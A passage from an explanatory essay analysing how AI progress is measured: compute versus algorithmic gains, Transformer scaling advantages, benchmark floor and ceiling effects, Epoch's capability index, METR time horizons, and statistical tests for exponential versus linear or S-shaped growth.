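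But a 5,000-fold increase is hard to reconcile with other estimates. Llama 2 70B has 70 billion weights and was trained on 2 trillion tokens. Mertens and colleagues count six operations per weight per token, which puts its training compute at 8.4 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. Five thousand times that is about eight times the largest training run in Epoch AI's data. Llama 2 is also a low starting point, because GPT-4, released four months earlier, used about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP.

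By a rough calculation, compute accounts for 81 percent of the combined gain on a logarithmic scale if it grew 5,000-fold and algorithms improved 7.5-fold. If GPT-4.5 used no more compute than the largest run in Epoch AI's data, 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, compute grew at most 25-fold from GPT-4, and its share is about 60 percent. The split is similar in Ho and colleagues' figures, where the best models' combined score rose by 0.55 a year and algorithms alone would have raised it by about 0.3, with a range of 0.1 to 0.5.

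Compute therefore seems to have contributed at least about half of recent progress in frontier AI, and possibly much more. Most of the extra compute came from buying more chips and using them for longer, so this doesn't mean that algorithms improve more slowly than chips.

### Taking a language model apart

The estimates so far treat algorithmic progress as a rate per year, like the growth in computing per dollar. The 2024 study of language models implies that algorithms became about 22,000 times as efficient in roughly a decade. If so, it should be possible to list the inventions responsible and measure how much each one contributed. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a yearly rate makes sense by trying to find those inventions.

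They measured each invention by its compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more compute it would take to match the improvement. They used ablation, which means removing one part of a system to see how much worse it gets. They took a small modern language model, replaced one component at a time with an older version, retrained it, and compared how much compute each model needed to reach the same loss.

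Most of the changes gave less than a 2-fold gain. These included changes to how a model tracks word order, how it keeps its internal numbers in a sensible range, and the rule that adjusts its weights. Changes to the learning-rate schedule, which sets how large the adjustments are at each stage of training, made almost no difference.

The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the individual results predicts that the modern model would be 21.7 times as efficient as the kind of network it replaced, but in the experiment it was only 7.9 times as efficient. Any estimate that combines published improvements one by one could therefore overstate the total gain.

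Gundlach and colleagues added estimates from other research for three things they hadn't tested: better data (3-fold), better ways of splitting text into tokens (about 1.6-fold) and mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token (2-fold). This brought the total improvement they could identify to 76-fold. The 22,000-fold estimate is about 290 times as large.

### An advantage that grows with compute

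They found most of the missing gain when they trained models of several sizes. Before 2017, the leading language models were mainly LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which process text one token at a time and keep a running memory of earlier tokens. The Transformer, introduced that year, can use all the earlier tokens directly. Nearly all leading language models since then have been Transformers.

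The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with compute. To reach a fairly high loss, which takes little compute, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer. It needed 29 times as much to reach a lower loss, and about 77 times as much at the compute levels of 2017. By contrast, removing the smaller changes made since 2017 from a modern Transformer reduced its efficiency by about the same factor at every size tested.

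This result explains one of OpenAI's fastest rates, the 6-month halving time for translation in the table. The translation system that needed 61 times less compute was a Transformer, and the older system it surpassed used LSTMs, so the rate comes from a single invention rather than a series of improvements.

The switch to the Transformer is also a counterexample to Ord's claim that better algorithms don't change how fast compute requirements grow as the target gets harder. The smaller changes since 2017 do fit his claim.

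Gundlach and colleagues found one other gain that depends on scale, the change from Kaplan's advice on model size to Hoffmann's. The two recipes give similar results for small training runs, but Kaplan's wastes more and more compute as the runs get larger. Extrapolated to a typical training run of 2023, about 1.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, the gains are:

| Change | Compute-equivalent gain | Doublings | Share of doublings |
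|---|---|---|---|
| From LSTM to Transformer | 352× | 8.5 | 72% |
| From Kaplan's recipe to Hoffmann's | 3.7× | 1.9 | 16% |
| All the other changes | 2.6× | 1.4 | 12% |
| Total | 3,360× | 11.7 | 100% |

Two changes account for 88 percent of the doublings. The total equals a gain of about 2.1-fold a year from 2012 to 2023. The 22,000-fold estimate is still 6.5 times larger, and Gundlach and colleagues suggest that data, tokenisation and many small improvements may explain the difference. The larger estimate may also be too high. They cite Parker Whitfill's argument that correcting for the link between newer algorithms and larger compute budgets could reduce it about tenfold.

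At 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP, by contrast, the total gain from algorithms could be as little as 20-fold. Over ten years, Moore's law gives a 32-fold gain, and the long-run trend in computing per dollar gives a 58-fold gain. Algorithms improved more slowly than chips for models that small, but faster than chips for frontier models.

Algorithmic progress therefore looks less like Moore's law, because one invention supplied most of the gain and nobody can predict when another of that size will come. Brooks made the same point when he called deep learning an isolated event.

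### The same progress against two baselines

Researchers kept finding steady yearly progress, which can happen even if a single invention was responsible for most of the gain. An example with made-up numbers shows how.

Suppose an old algorithm and a new one are equally good at 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP. With *C* for compute, their reducible errors are proportional to:

- (*C*/10<sup>15</sup>)<sup>−0.06</sup> for the old algorithm
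- (*C*/10<sup>15</sup>)<sup>−0.08</sup> for the new one

A developer trains a model with the new algorithm on *C*. To get the same error from the old algorithm, the developer would need a larger amount, *C*′, for which

(*C*′/10<sup>15</sup>)<sup>−0.06</sup> = (*C*/10<sup>15</sup>)<sup>−0.08</sup>

Solving for *C*′ and dividing by *C* gives the compute-equivalent gain:

*C*′/*C* = (*C*/10<sup>15</sup>)<sup>1/3</sup>

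Each thousandfold increase in compute therefore makes the gain ten times as large. Suppose the leading developer's compute grows a thousandfold every six years, a small developer's stays the same, and nobody invents anything else.

| Year | Leading developer's compute (FLOP) | Its gain over the old algorithm | Its gain over the new algorithm | Small developer's gain over the old algorithm, at 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP |
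|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10<sup>18</sup> | 10× | 1× | 10× |
| 6 | 10<sup>21</sup> | 100× | 1× | 10× |
| 12 | 10<sup>24</sup> | 1,000× | 1× | 10× |

The efficiency of the leading models has grown by 47 percent a year for twelve years when compared with the old algorithm, but has not improved at all when compared with the new one. Both calculations are correct. This exponential growth comes entirely from the growth in compute, and it would stop if the developer's budget stopped growing.

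Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers trained on increasing amounts of compute. The models' efficiency relative to LSTMs grows 63 percent a year, but their efficiency relative to ordinary Transformers stays at about two times, so its growth rate is zero. Extrapolating the 63 percent could therefore give correct forecasts of the gain over LSTMs even if nobody improved on today's algorithms.

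Measured algorithmic progress could therefore slow if spending on AI stopped growing, even if researchers still had enough compute for their experiments. The 63 percent figure is based on compute growing 4.1-fold a year. If compute grew only 1.5-fold a year, as chips alone allow, the same advantage would grow by about 15 percent a year.

### How well the explanation holds up

The 352-fold figure relies on a long extrapolation, because Gundlach and colleagues' largest Transformer had 29 million weights, a tiny fraction of the size of a leading model in 2023. A small error in either slope therefore produces a large error in the estimated gain at frontier scale. Tadepalli quotes a total of 6,930-fold, apparently from an earlier version of the same research, which is about twice the 3,360 in the table. The share due to the two large changes is more certain than the total, because it stayed above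 half when Gundlach and colleagues made the difference between the slopes 25 percent larger or smaller.

Their LSTMs may also have been tuned less well than their Transformers, since researchers have spent years learning how to train large Transformers and comparatively little time on large LSTMs. With better settings at each size, the LSTMs might have scaled better, which would shrink the Transformer's advantage.

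The best evidence that Gundlach and colleagues are missing something comes from *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. In it, Cunningham and colleagues report that algorithmic progress cut the training time needed to match GPT-2's loss by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. The switch from LSTMs to Transformers can't explain any of this, because GPT-2 was already a Transformer. The other changes that Gundlach and colleagues identified up to 2023 together account for only about a 10-fold gain, even at frontier scale.

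Some of the difference may come from improvements made since 2023 and from better training data, which Gundlach and colleagues didn't test. Some may come from measuring time instead of compute, because better code can run the same operations faster on the same chip without saving any compute. Even so, 700-fold is a lot for these factors to explain, and it suggests that progress at a modest, fixed scale has been faster than the ablation experiments imply.

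Cunningham and colleagues nevertheless accept that past progress has favoured large-scale training. They say that Gundlach and colleagues' results rule out the usual assumption that capability is algorithmic quality multiplied by training compute:

*capability* = *A* × *T*

They offer an extreme alternative:

*capability* = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*

Here min(*A*, *T*) is the smaller of the two numbers. If *T* is 10, raising *A* from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100. Raising *A* further to 1,000 does nothing, because there isn't enough compute to use the better algorithms. Under the usual assumption, capability would reach 10,000.

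They also suggest a less pessimistic explanation. Researchers may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because they expected compute to keep growing. If compute stopped growing, they would have more reason to look for algorithms that make better use of a fixed amount. The historical record can't show how well they would succeed, because compute grew throughout the period it covers.

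### Do algorithms lag behind chips?

Algorithms, like chips, have improved exponentially since 2012, rather than staying flat or improving linearly. At frontier scale, even Gundlach and colleagues' lower estimate of 2.1-fold a year is faster than the 1.5-fold growth in computing per dollar. They found that algorithms improved more slowly than chips at 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP, but an Nvidia H100 at peak speed can do that much calculation in about ten seconds, and few people now train language models that small for practical use.

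The claim may have been closer to the truth in earlier decades. A 1 MIPS computer of the kind Moravec describes would perform about 3 × 10<sup>13</sup> operations in a year, about 300 times fewer than the smallest amount in that comparison. If the best algorithms are better only with large amounts of compute, researchers in 1990 were unlikely to recognise one. Nobody has measured modern methods with so little compute, so this is only a possible explanation of why algorithms seemed not to improve.

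Kosko's description of AI as old algorithms on faster computers is also partly right. The Transformer was new in 2017, two years after he wrote, and more computing would not have turned an LSTM into one. But most of its measured advantage appears only in large training runs, which developers could afford because computing had become cheaper and their budgets had grown. Algorithms have also improved more slowly than the compute used to train frontier models has grown. That compute has grown about 5-fold a year, while most estimates of algorithmic gains are 2- to 3-fold a year. The estimates of 6-fold and 9-fold are too uncertain to show that algorithms improved faster.

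## Why the choice of measure changes the shape of the curve

Gundlach and colleagues found that algorithmic efficiency grew when measured against LSTMs but not when measured against Transformers. The shape of capability growth depends just as much on the choice of measure. The same series of models can improve linearly on one scale, exponentially on another and along an S-curve on a third, with all three measurements correct.

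### Floors and ceilings

Most benchmarks report the percentage of tasks a model gets right. If nearly all the tasks are too hard, models can improve a great deal and still score close to zero (a floor effect). If nearly all are easy, the score has almost no room to rise (a ceiling effect). Between these extremes, the score can climb very fast.

ARC-AGI, a series of reasoning tests run by the ARC Prize Foundation, shows both effects. In the first two versions, a model sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. People find this fairly easy. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that every task in the second version, ARC-AGI-2, was solved by at least two members of the public without training.

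*ARC-AGI-2* (2025) gives scores for the same systems on both versions in May 2025:

| System | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Icecuber (a 2020 program) | 17.0% | 1.6% |
| Claude 3.7 | 21.2% | 0.9% |
| o1-pro | 23.3% | 0.9% |
| o3-mini | 34.5% | 3.0% |
| o4-mini | 41.8% | 2.4% |
| o3 | 53.0% | 3.0% |
| ARChitects (a 2024 competition entry) | 56.0% | 2.5% |

On the first version, the best system scores more than three times as high as Icecuber, the 2020 program. On the second, Icecuber beats two much newer language models, and no system scores above 3 percent. The test's makers don't treat scores below 5 percent as meaningful, because lucky pattern matches can produce them. Someone who saw only the right-hand column would conclude that there had been almost no progress in five years.

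The scores then rose sharply. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) reports a verified 72.9 percent on 3 February 2026 for a system that generates many candidate answers and judges them against each other. The best commercial entry had about 54 percent. The record reached 84.6 percent later that month, and in September OpenAI claimed 95.0 percent for its new model in *GPT-6 Astra*.

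The record therefore rose by about 9 percentage points a month from May 2025 to February 2026, and by 1.5 a month after that. This looks like a slowdown to a sixth of the earlier pace, but part of it is a ceiling effect, since only 15.4 points were left to gain. The log-odds of a score *s*, ln(*s*/(1 − *s*)), have no floor or ceiling. On that scale the monthly gain fell from 0.58 to 0.18, or to about a third. Progress on this test probably did slow, though by less than the percentages suggest. (The starting score of 3.0 percent is within the noise, so the first rate is very rough.)

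ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, tests models on unfamiliar games without instructions. Buntz (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score at launch, 0.50 percent. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that newer models at first scored lower, with GPT-5.5 at 0.43 percent and Opus 4.7 at 0.18 percent. By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7 percent.

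The scoring rule exaggerates this jump. In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the score depends on the square of a model's efficiency, which is the number of actions a person takes divided by the number the model takes. A model that needs ten times as many actions as a person gets 1 percent, and one that needs twice as many gets 25 percent. If a model finished every game and cut its actions from 14 times the human number to 1.26 times, its efficiency would rise 11-fold, but its score would rise more than 120-fold, from 0.5 to 63 percent. Real scores near zero also include games that the model never finished, so this example doesn't reconstruct what happened between March and September.

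The testing software also affects the score. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 99.9 percent for the same model when the software preserves its hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. The 62.7 percent comes from standard software that carries forward only the notes the model selects. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet accepts general-purpose settings that are open to all customers, but not software written to beat the test. Either kind of score may be fair, but a chart that switched from the standard software to the other would show a 37-point gain with no change in the model.

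A steep rise can also come from the mix of tasks. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* uses the example of FrontierMath, a set of 300 hard mathematics problems. A new model that scores 20 percentage points higher has solved 60 more problems. The score alone doesn't show whether mathematical ability is improving faster or the model has just acquired one skill that 60 similar problems all depended on.

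### Joining many benchmarks into one index

No single benchmark is useful for long, so Epoch AI combines many of them in its Capabilities Index (ECI). The method comes from school testing, where examiners need to compare pupils who sat different exams. Ho and colleagues assume that a model's score on a benchmark is

*score* = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−*α*(*C* − *D*)</sup>)

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *α* is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. If *C* equals *D*, the model scores 50 percent. If *C* is far below *D*, the score is close to zero, which is the floor effect.

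Nobody knows *C*, *D* or *α* in advance, so Ho and colleagues estimate them all together:

1. They collected 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, and dropped models with scores on three benchmarks or fewer.
2. A program adjusted every capability, difficulty and slope until the formula's predictions were as close as possible to the real scores.
3. To fix the scale, they set the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, to 0 and its slope to 1. Otherwise they could add 10 to every capability and every difficulty without changing any prediction.

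This method is somewhat circular. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, models count as capable if they do well on difficult benchmarks, and benchmarks count as difficult if capable models do badly on them. The problem is solvable because some models have taken more than one benchmark. If models A and B took an easy test, and B and C took a hard one, the program can use B's scores on both to compare A with C.

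On this scale, the best models improved by about 0.55 units a year, with a range of 0.45 to 0.67. Ho and colleagues' formula doesn't include dates or compute, so the straight line isn't built into it. The published index now covers 41 benchmarks, by Epoch AI's count, and uses a scale with larger numbers, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch AI's two estimates of the index's recent growth are 14 and 15 points a year.

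Ho and colleagues find that the line steepens in April 2024, when growth rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year. That is a 1.95-fold increase, just short of the doubling they had set as their threshold for an acceleration. When they tested the method on simulated data with no acceleration, it wrongly detected one 38 percent of the time on average.

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, suggests that the benchmarks may have caused the break in the index. Many new ones appeared from 2024 onwards, mostly on mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which are the strengths of the reasoning models that arrived at about the same time. The newer benchmarks also have slopes about 1.5 times as steep on average as those of older ones, so they separate similar models more sharply. METR's suite has a comparable join, where very short software tasks give way to longer ones, and models reached it at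 around the same time. If Lewis is right, the acceleration in METR's time horizons doesn't independently confirm the one in the index. He calls the evidence far from conclusive, and better reasoning models could also have produced a real acceleration.

His objection to the scale itself is harder to answer. According to Epoch AI, a gain from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. That holds only if the S-curve in the formula has the right shape and that shape is the same for every benchmark. Other curves can fit the scores about as well and would space the models differently. So the index is more reliable for ranking models than for showing that one gap is exactly twice another.

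### From index points to hours

Ho and colleagues also compared their capability scores with METR's 50% time horizons. They fitted a line to about 60 percent of the models that had both measurements and checked it on the rest. The logarithm of the horizon rose in a straight line with capability:

*h* = e<sup>3.69*C* − 4.58</sup>

where *h* is the horizon in minutes. The fit explains 85 percent of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. GPT-4, with a capability of 1.60, gets a predicted horizon of 3.8 minutes, and GPT-5, at 2.65, gets about three hours. METR's own estimates are 3.5 minutes and a little over three and a half hours.

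If capability rises by 0.55 in a year, the exponent rises by 3.69 × 0.55 = 2.03, so the horizon grows by a factor of

e<sup>2.03</sup> ≈ 7.6

The doubling time is 12 × ln 2 / 2.03, or 4.1 months. It is 5.0 months at the low end of the range for capability growth, 0.45 units a year, and 3.4 months at the high end, 0.67 units a year. By the same conversion, the doubling time fell from 6.4 months to 3.3 months at the break in April 2024.

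This table applies the formulas to an imaginary series of models that starts at GPT-4's level and gains 0.55 units every year. The benchmark is also imaginary, with a difficulty of 2.7 and a slope of 5.

| Year | Capability | Benchmark score | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.60 | 0.4% | 3.8 minutes |
| 1 | 2.15 | 6% | 29 minutes |
| 2 | 2.70 | 50% | 3.6 hours |
| 3 | 3.25 | 94% | 28 hours |
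| 4 | 3.80 | 99.6% | 210 hours |

Capability rises linearly, the benchmark score follows an S-curve, and the horizon grows exponentially. Someone watching the benchmark would report a flat first year, a breakthrough in the next two and a plateau in the fourth, even though the horizon grows 7.6-fold every year.

METR's horizons form a nearly straight line on a logarithmic axis, much like the line in Epoch AI's chart of the ECI. Lewis calls the two charts "essentially the same picture with a transformed y-axis".

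### Does the exponential come from the conversion?

METR's exponential may come from converting scores into hours. Lewis finds that the share of METR's tasks that models complete has risen roughly linearly, with a steeper slope since 2024, and that completing another 6 percent of the tasks corresponds to about one doubling of the time horizon.

The shape changes because METR's tasks range in length from one second to 20 hours, or about 16 doublings. If a suite had equal numbers of tasks in each doubling, each group would hold about 6 percent of the tasks. A model that mastered the next group would raise its score by about 6 points and double its time horizon. Steady gains in the score would therefore appear as exponential growth in the time horizon.

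Lewis thinks the exponential growth in time horizons may have more to do with people than with AI. The time a person needs for a task seems to grow exponentially as the task gets harder for that person. A mathematics student might answer an exam question in an hour that would take somebody else weeks with a textbook, but few people would call the student hundreds of times as good at mathematics. If human times work like this, a model whose ability rises linearly will have an exponentially growing time horizon.

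He also points out that if hours measure capability directly, the gain from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 was larger than everything AI had achieved up to Opus 4.5. On METR's corrected figures, the horizon rose by 426 minutes, from 293 to 719. The confidence intervals at that length are very wide, but in any exponential series that more than doubles between two models, the gain exceeds the previous total.

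The best argument for measuring capability in hours rather than index points is that exponential growth makes sense only for a quantity with meaningful ratios. Zero hours means no task at all, and four hours is twice two hours whoever designs the test. The zero of the ECI is arbitrary, as it is for temperature in Celsius, where 20 degrees isn't twice as hot as 10. Ho and colleagues put GPT-5's capability at 2.65, but it scores 150 on the published index, so "twice GPT-5's score" would mean different things on the two scales. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, which is sceptical of most charts of benchmark scores, counts METR's horizons among the few measures with natural units.

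The arithmetic also didn't guarantee METR's result. Models could have never got past one-hour tasks, or failed at random regardless of length, as they seemed to on SWE-Lancer when price was used as a proxy for hours. Lewis accepts that the relationship between task length and success is an empirical finding.

The length of software task that models can complete has grown exponentially, and this is not an artefact of the choice of scale. Saying that "AI capability" has grown exponentially also assumes that a system that can do tasks twice as long is twice as capable. This is reasonable if capability means useful work, since employers pay for labour by the hour. But as *General capability* notes, METR's studies of software developers found effects from AI tools ranging from a 20 percent slowdown to a 20 percent speed-up, while the horizon rose from about one hour to five. Lewis concludes that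 money is the least bad measure because people know why they should care about wages or unemployment, though these also depend on much besides AI.

### Small gains on every step

There is also a mechanical reason why slow progress on short tasks can produce fast progress on long ones. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, consider a task made of many steps, all of which must go right. If a model succeeds at each step with probability *p*, its chance of getting through *H* steps is *p*<sup>*H*</sup>. Setting this to one half and taking logarithms gives the length it completes half the time:

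*H* = ln(0.5) / ln(*p*)

| Success on each step | Gain (percentage points) | Steps completed half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | | 7 |
| 99% | 9 | 69 |
| 99.9% | 0.9 | 693 |
| 99.99% | 0.09 | 6,931 |

Raising accuracy per step from 99 to 99.9 percent would look trivial on a benchmark of single steps, but it makes the task a model can complete ten times as long. When *p* is close to 1, *H* is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles *H*. A model whose error rate halved every seven months would double its horizon every seven months, while its accuracy on single steps rose slowly towards 100 percent. People who believe capability grows exponentially therefore have a good answer to the diminishing returns in scaling laws, at least for long chains of steps.

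The formula assumes that every step is equally likely to fail and that a model can never correct a mistake. Sinha and colleagues tested the first assumption with a task that required no outside knowledge or planning. They gave models a dictionary that matched common five-letter words to whole numbers between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total.

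Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time. But even the best in this experiment, a version of Alibaba's Qwen3 with 32 billion weights, fell below 50 percent within 15 turns. With a constant success rate of 99 percent per turn, it would have taken about 69 turns to fall that far. Larger models lasted much longer than small ones, even though the small ones were close to perfect on a single step.

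Earlier mistakes were part of the problem. When Sinha and colleagues put wrong answers into the record of earlier turns, models made more errors later on, including the larger models. Models that reason before answering didn't have this weakness. They also completed far more steps in one turn, with GPT-5 completing over 2,100 and Claude 4 Sonnet 432. According to the formula, a model needs only one-fifth the error rate per step to complete five times as many steps. At 50 percent success on the whole task, that would mean an accuracy of 99.97 percent on each step instead of 99.84 percent.

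Real projects are easier than the simple formula assumes in some ways, because a programmer can test code and fix it, and harder in others, because some steps need an idea the model doesn't have. METR's fitted curves are also flatter than the formula predicts. The formula shows how small gains in accuracy can produce an exponential, but it doesn't establish that METR's exponential arose this way.

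### Research skill on three scales

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) is a benchmark that produces three different curves from roughly the same models. It measures one part of research taste, the ability to design good experiments and draw the right conclusions from them. Each of its eight tasks is an open-ended problem in AI development, such as choosing training data. The model under test only proposes experiments and interprets the results. A second model, the same in every run, writes the code and runs it on a single H100 chip for up to 40 hours of computing. At least two human experts attempted each task under the same rules, and their best attempt became the standard.

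The main measure is the compute multiplier. If the expert needs 40 hours of computing to reach a certain score and a model needs 20 on the same hardware, the model's multiplier is 2. Like hours of human work, the multiplier has a natural zero and meaningful ratios. The best of the 20 models, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, with an interval of 1.15 to 4.37.

Jaffe and Sherburn also compared final scores regardless of computing time, on a scale where 0 is a very weak solution and 1 is the expert's. In a separate test, models had to predict the results of 1,173 experiments.

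| Measure | Trend | Shape |
|---|---|---|
| Compute multiplier, to December 2025 | Doubles every 14.0 months (6.6–54) | Exponential |
| Compute multiplier, since December 2025 | Doubles every 3.0 months (1.7–5.0) | Faster exponential |
| Final score relative to the expert | Doubles every 14.6 months (8.4–29.8) | Exponential, no clear acceleration |
| Error in predicting results | Falls by about 0.05 a year | Roughly linear so far |

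At the recent rates, the compute multiplier grows 8-fold in nine months, while the relative final score grows only 1.5-fold. One likely reason is that research has diminishing returns. Late in a project, an expert may spend many hours on a small improvement, so a model slightly better at choosing experiments can reach the same score in far less time. The prediction error can't keep falling linearly, because repeated runs of the same experiment give different results. Jaffe and Sherburn estimate that this noise alone leaves an error of at least 0.21, so they fitted an S-curve.

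The final score relative to the expert is a less natural unit than the compute multiplier, because its zero depends on the choice of weak solution. But the compute multiplier also depends on the eight tasks, the experts and the computing budget, so it isn't a universal measure of research ability. Its results for individual tasks often differ by orders of magnitude. The tasks also come with a quick, reliable score, which real research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring on four of the tasks, the multipliers of the two models they tested fell by roughly half, though with so few tasks the drop wasn't statistically significant.

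They also compared the compute multiplier with the ECI. Before December 2025, the multiplier doubled with every 15.7-point rise in the index. Since then, it has doubled with every 4.6 points, close to the 5 points that Epoch AI originally matched to a doubling of METR's horizon. The number of index points that corresponds to a doubling in a practical skill can therefore change more than threefold.

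## How to tell an early exponential from a straight line or an S-curve

People who agree on a measure, such as METR's time horizon, can still disagree about the shape of its curve. A short run of noisy measurements fits a straight line, an exponential and the start of an S-curve about equally well. Whether the record is long enough to tell them apart depends mostly on how large the errors are and how many times the quantity has doubled.

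### How far an exponential strays from a straight line

Suppose a quantity starts at 1 and doubles every two years. Its graph curves upwards, so between the start and end of a period it runs below the straight line joining those two points. This table gives the widest gap between the curve and the line.

| Length of record | Doublings | Value at the end | Widest gap | Gap as a share of the quantity at that moment |
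|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.5 | 1.41 | 0.018 | 1.5% |
| 2 years | 1 | 2 | 0.086 | 6% |
| 4 years | 2 | 4 | 0.51 | 23% |
| 8 years | 4 | 16 | 4.7 | 87% |

If measurements are typically off by 10 percent, a year of data won't distinguish an exponential from a straight line. Averaging reduces random error only by the square root of the number of measurements, so even with exact endpoints, it would take nearly 180 measurements in the middle of the year to bring the error down to half the gap between the two. Over four years, the gap is more than twice the error of a single measurement, so one measurement near the middle would often be enough.

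In practice the test is harder, because the line doesn't have to pass through the endpoints. A line 12 percent below the one through the endpoints stays within 12 percent of the exponential for all four years, and 12 percent is hardly more than the noise.

The gap depends on the number of doublings, *n*, not on calendar time. Up to about two doublings, the gap is roughly 0.06*n*<sup>2</sup> as a share of the quantity, so doubling the length of the record roughly quadruples that share. A quantity that doubles every four months would curve as much in eight months as the one in the table does in four years.

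METR's horizons double about that fast, but their errors are much larger than 10 percent. The confidence intervals run from about half the estimate to twice it, or wider. A gap has to be about that large to be convincing, which takes roughly four doublings.

The time horizon doubled 7.7 times between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.6. A straight line between those two models gives a horizon of about seven hours for a model released in December 2024, while an exponential gives about 85 minutes. Lee lists a horizon of 40 minutes for o1, which OpenAI released that month. The exponential estimate is too high by a factor of two and the linear estimate by a factor of eleven, so METR's record is long enough to rule out linear growth in hours.

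### Testing a fitted curve

The usual first step is to plot the logarithm of the data, which turns an exponential into a straight line. This suits measurements whose errors grow in proportion to their size, because a 10 percent error covers the same distance anywhere on a log scale. Epoch AI takes the logarithm of METR's time horizons before testing for an acceleration, so that the starting trend is roughly linear.

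The next check is the residuals, the differences between the measurements and the fitted curve. If the curve has the right shape, they scatter around zero without a pattern. A straight line fitted to an exponential leaves measurements above the line at both ends and below it in the middle. Even the logarithms of METR's horizons show a little of this pattern, since the doubling time is shorter when the fit starts in 2024 instead of 2019.

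Such a bend could be a lasting change in the growth rate or a single jump, and which it looks like can depend on the models included. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a commentary on METR's investigation of Anthropic, argues that the company's capability scores for public models alone could be read as a one-time jump at Claude Mythos with an otherwise unchanged growth rate, but that including its unreleased models makes this reading much harder to defend. However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) warns that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations.

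A curve with more adjustable numbers (parameters) usually fits better whether or not it is right. Statisticians therefore penalise extra parameters. One common score, the Akaike information criterion, is

AIC = *n* ln(*S*/*n*) + 2*p*

where *n* is the number of measurements, *S* is the sum of the squared residuals and *p* is the number of parameters. Lower is better. With 15 measurements, a third parameter has to reduce *S* by at least 12 percent to pay for itself. (For samples this small, statisticians often use a stiffer penalty.) The score can only compare curves fitted to the same numbers, so it can't compare a fit to minutes with a fit to the logarithms of minutes.

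The most demanding test is to fit a curve to the earlier data and see how well it predicts the later data. For example, a straight line through the time horizons of just GPT-4 (3.5 minutes) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (60 minutes) predicts about an hour and a half for February 2026, while an exponential predicts about four hours. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 is 12 hours, and even the bottom of its confidence interval is over five hours. Both forecasts were too low, but the straight line was much further off.

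Exponential forecasts have missed on other measures too. One group of researchers measured the length of task that models can do without first writing out any reasoning. The group's median forecast, based on data up to April 2026, was that this horizon could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and would reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade. According to *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had probably already reached 15 to 40 minutes in September 2026. The estimate is rough, with a wider range of 8 minutes to an hour, because the model could do nearly everything in the test. Even 8 minutes is longer than the 7 minutes forecast for 2028.

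### A constant can make an exponential look flat

A pure exponential has no flat part and no knee, but adding a constant gives it both. Here the constant is 20, and the exponential part starts at 1 and doubles every two years.

| Year | Exponential part | Total | Added in two years | Growth in two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 21 | | |
| 2 | 2 | 22 | 1 | 5% |
| 4 | 4 | 24 | 2 | 9% |
| 6 | 8 | 28 | 4 | 17% |
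| 8 | 16 | 36 | 8 | 29% |
| 10 | 32 | 52 | 16 | 44% |
| 12 | 64 | 84 | 32 | 62% |

With errors of 10 percent, the total looks flat for the first three years. It seems to take off around year 9, when the exponential part overtakes the constant. This knee is real in that it stays in the same year however far the chart extends. On a logarithmic axis, the total bends upwards, as if the doubling time were shrinking, although the exponential part doubles every two years throughout.

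Subtracting each total from the next removes the constant and leaves increases that double each time, so the remedy is to look at the increases instead of the totals. But subtracting also magnifies the noise. If two totals near 20 are each off by about 2, the difference between them is off by about 3, which hides the first two increases.

Constants of this kind occur in AI. On a multiple-choice test with four options, a model that guesses gets about 25 percent, and real ability adds to that. AI could therefore have been improving exponentially all along while its scores looked flat. But anyone who claims this needs independent evidence of the constant, such as a known guessing rate, because choosing the constant afterwards can make many flat-then-steep records look exponential.

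A fast exponential added to a slow one has a similar effect. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* estimates that horizons grew about 3-fold a year before 2024 and about 10-fold a year afterwards. Either the growth rate changed, or a new source of progress, reinforcement learning, had been growing quickly from a small base. The post predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of compute spending. That hadn't happened by November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that METR's updated doubling time is about 3.6 months, which is still about 10-fold a year.

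### Why early data can't locate a ceiling

The standard S-curve is the logistic curve,

*y* = *L* / (1 + e<sup>−*k*(*t* − *t*<sub>0</sub>)</sup>)

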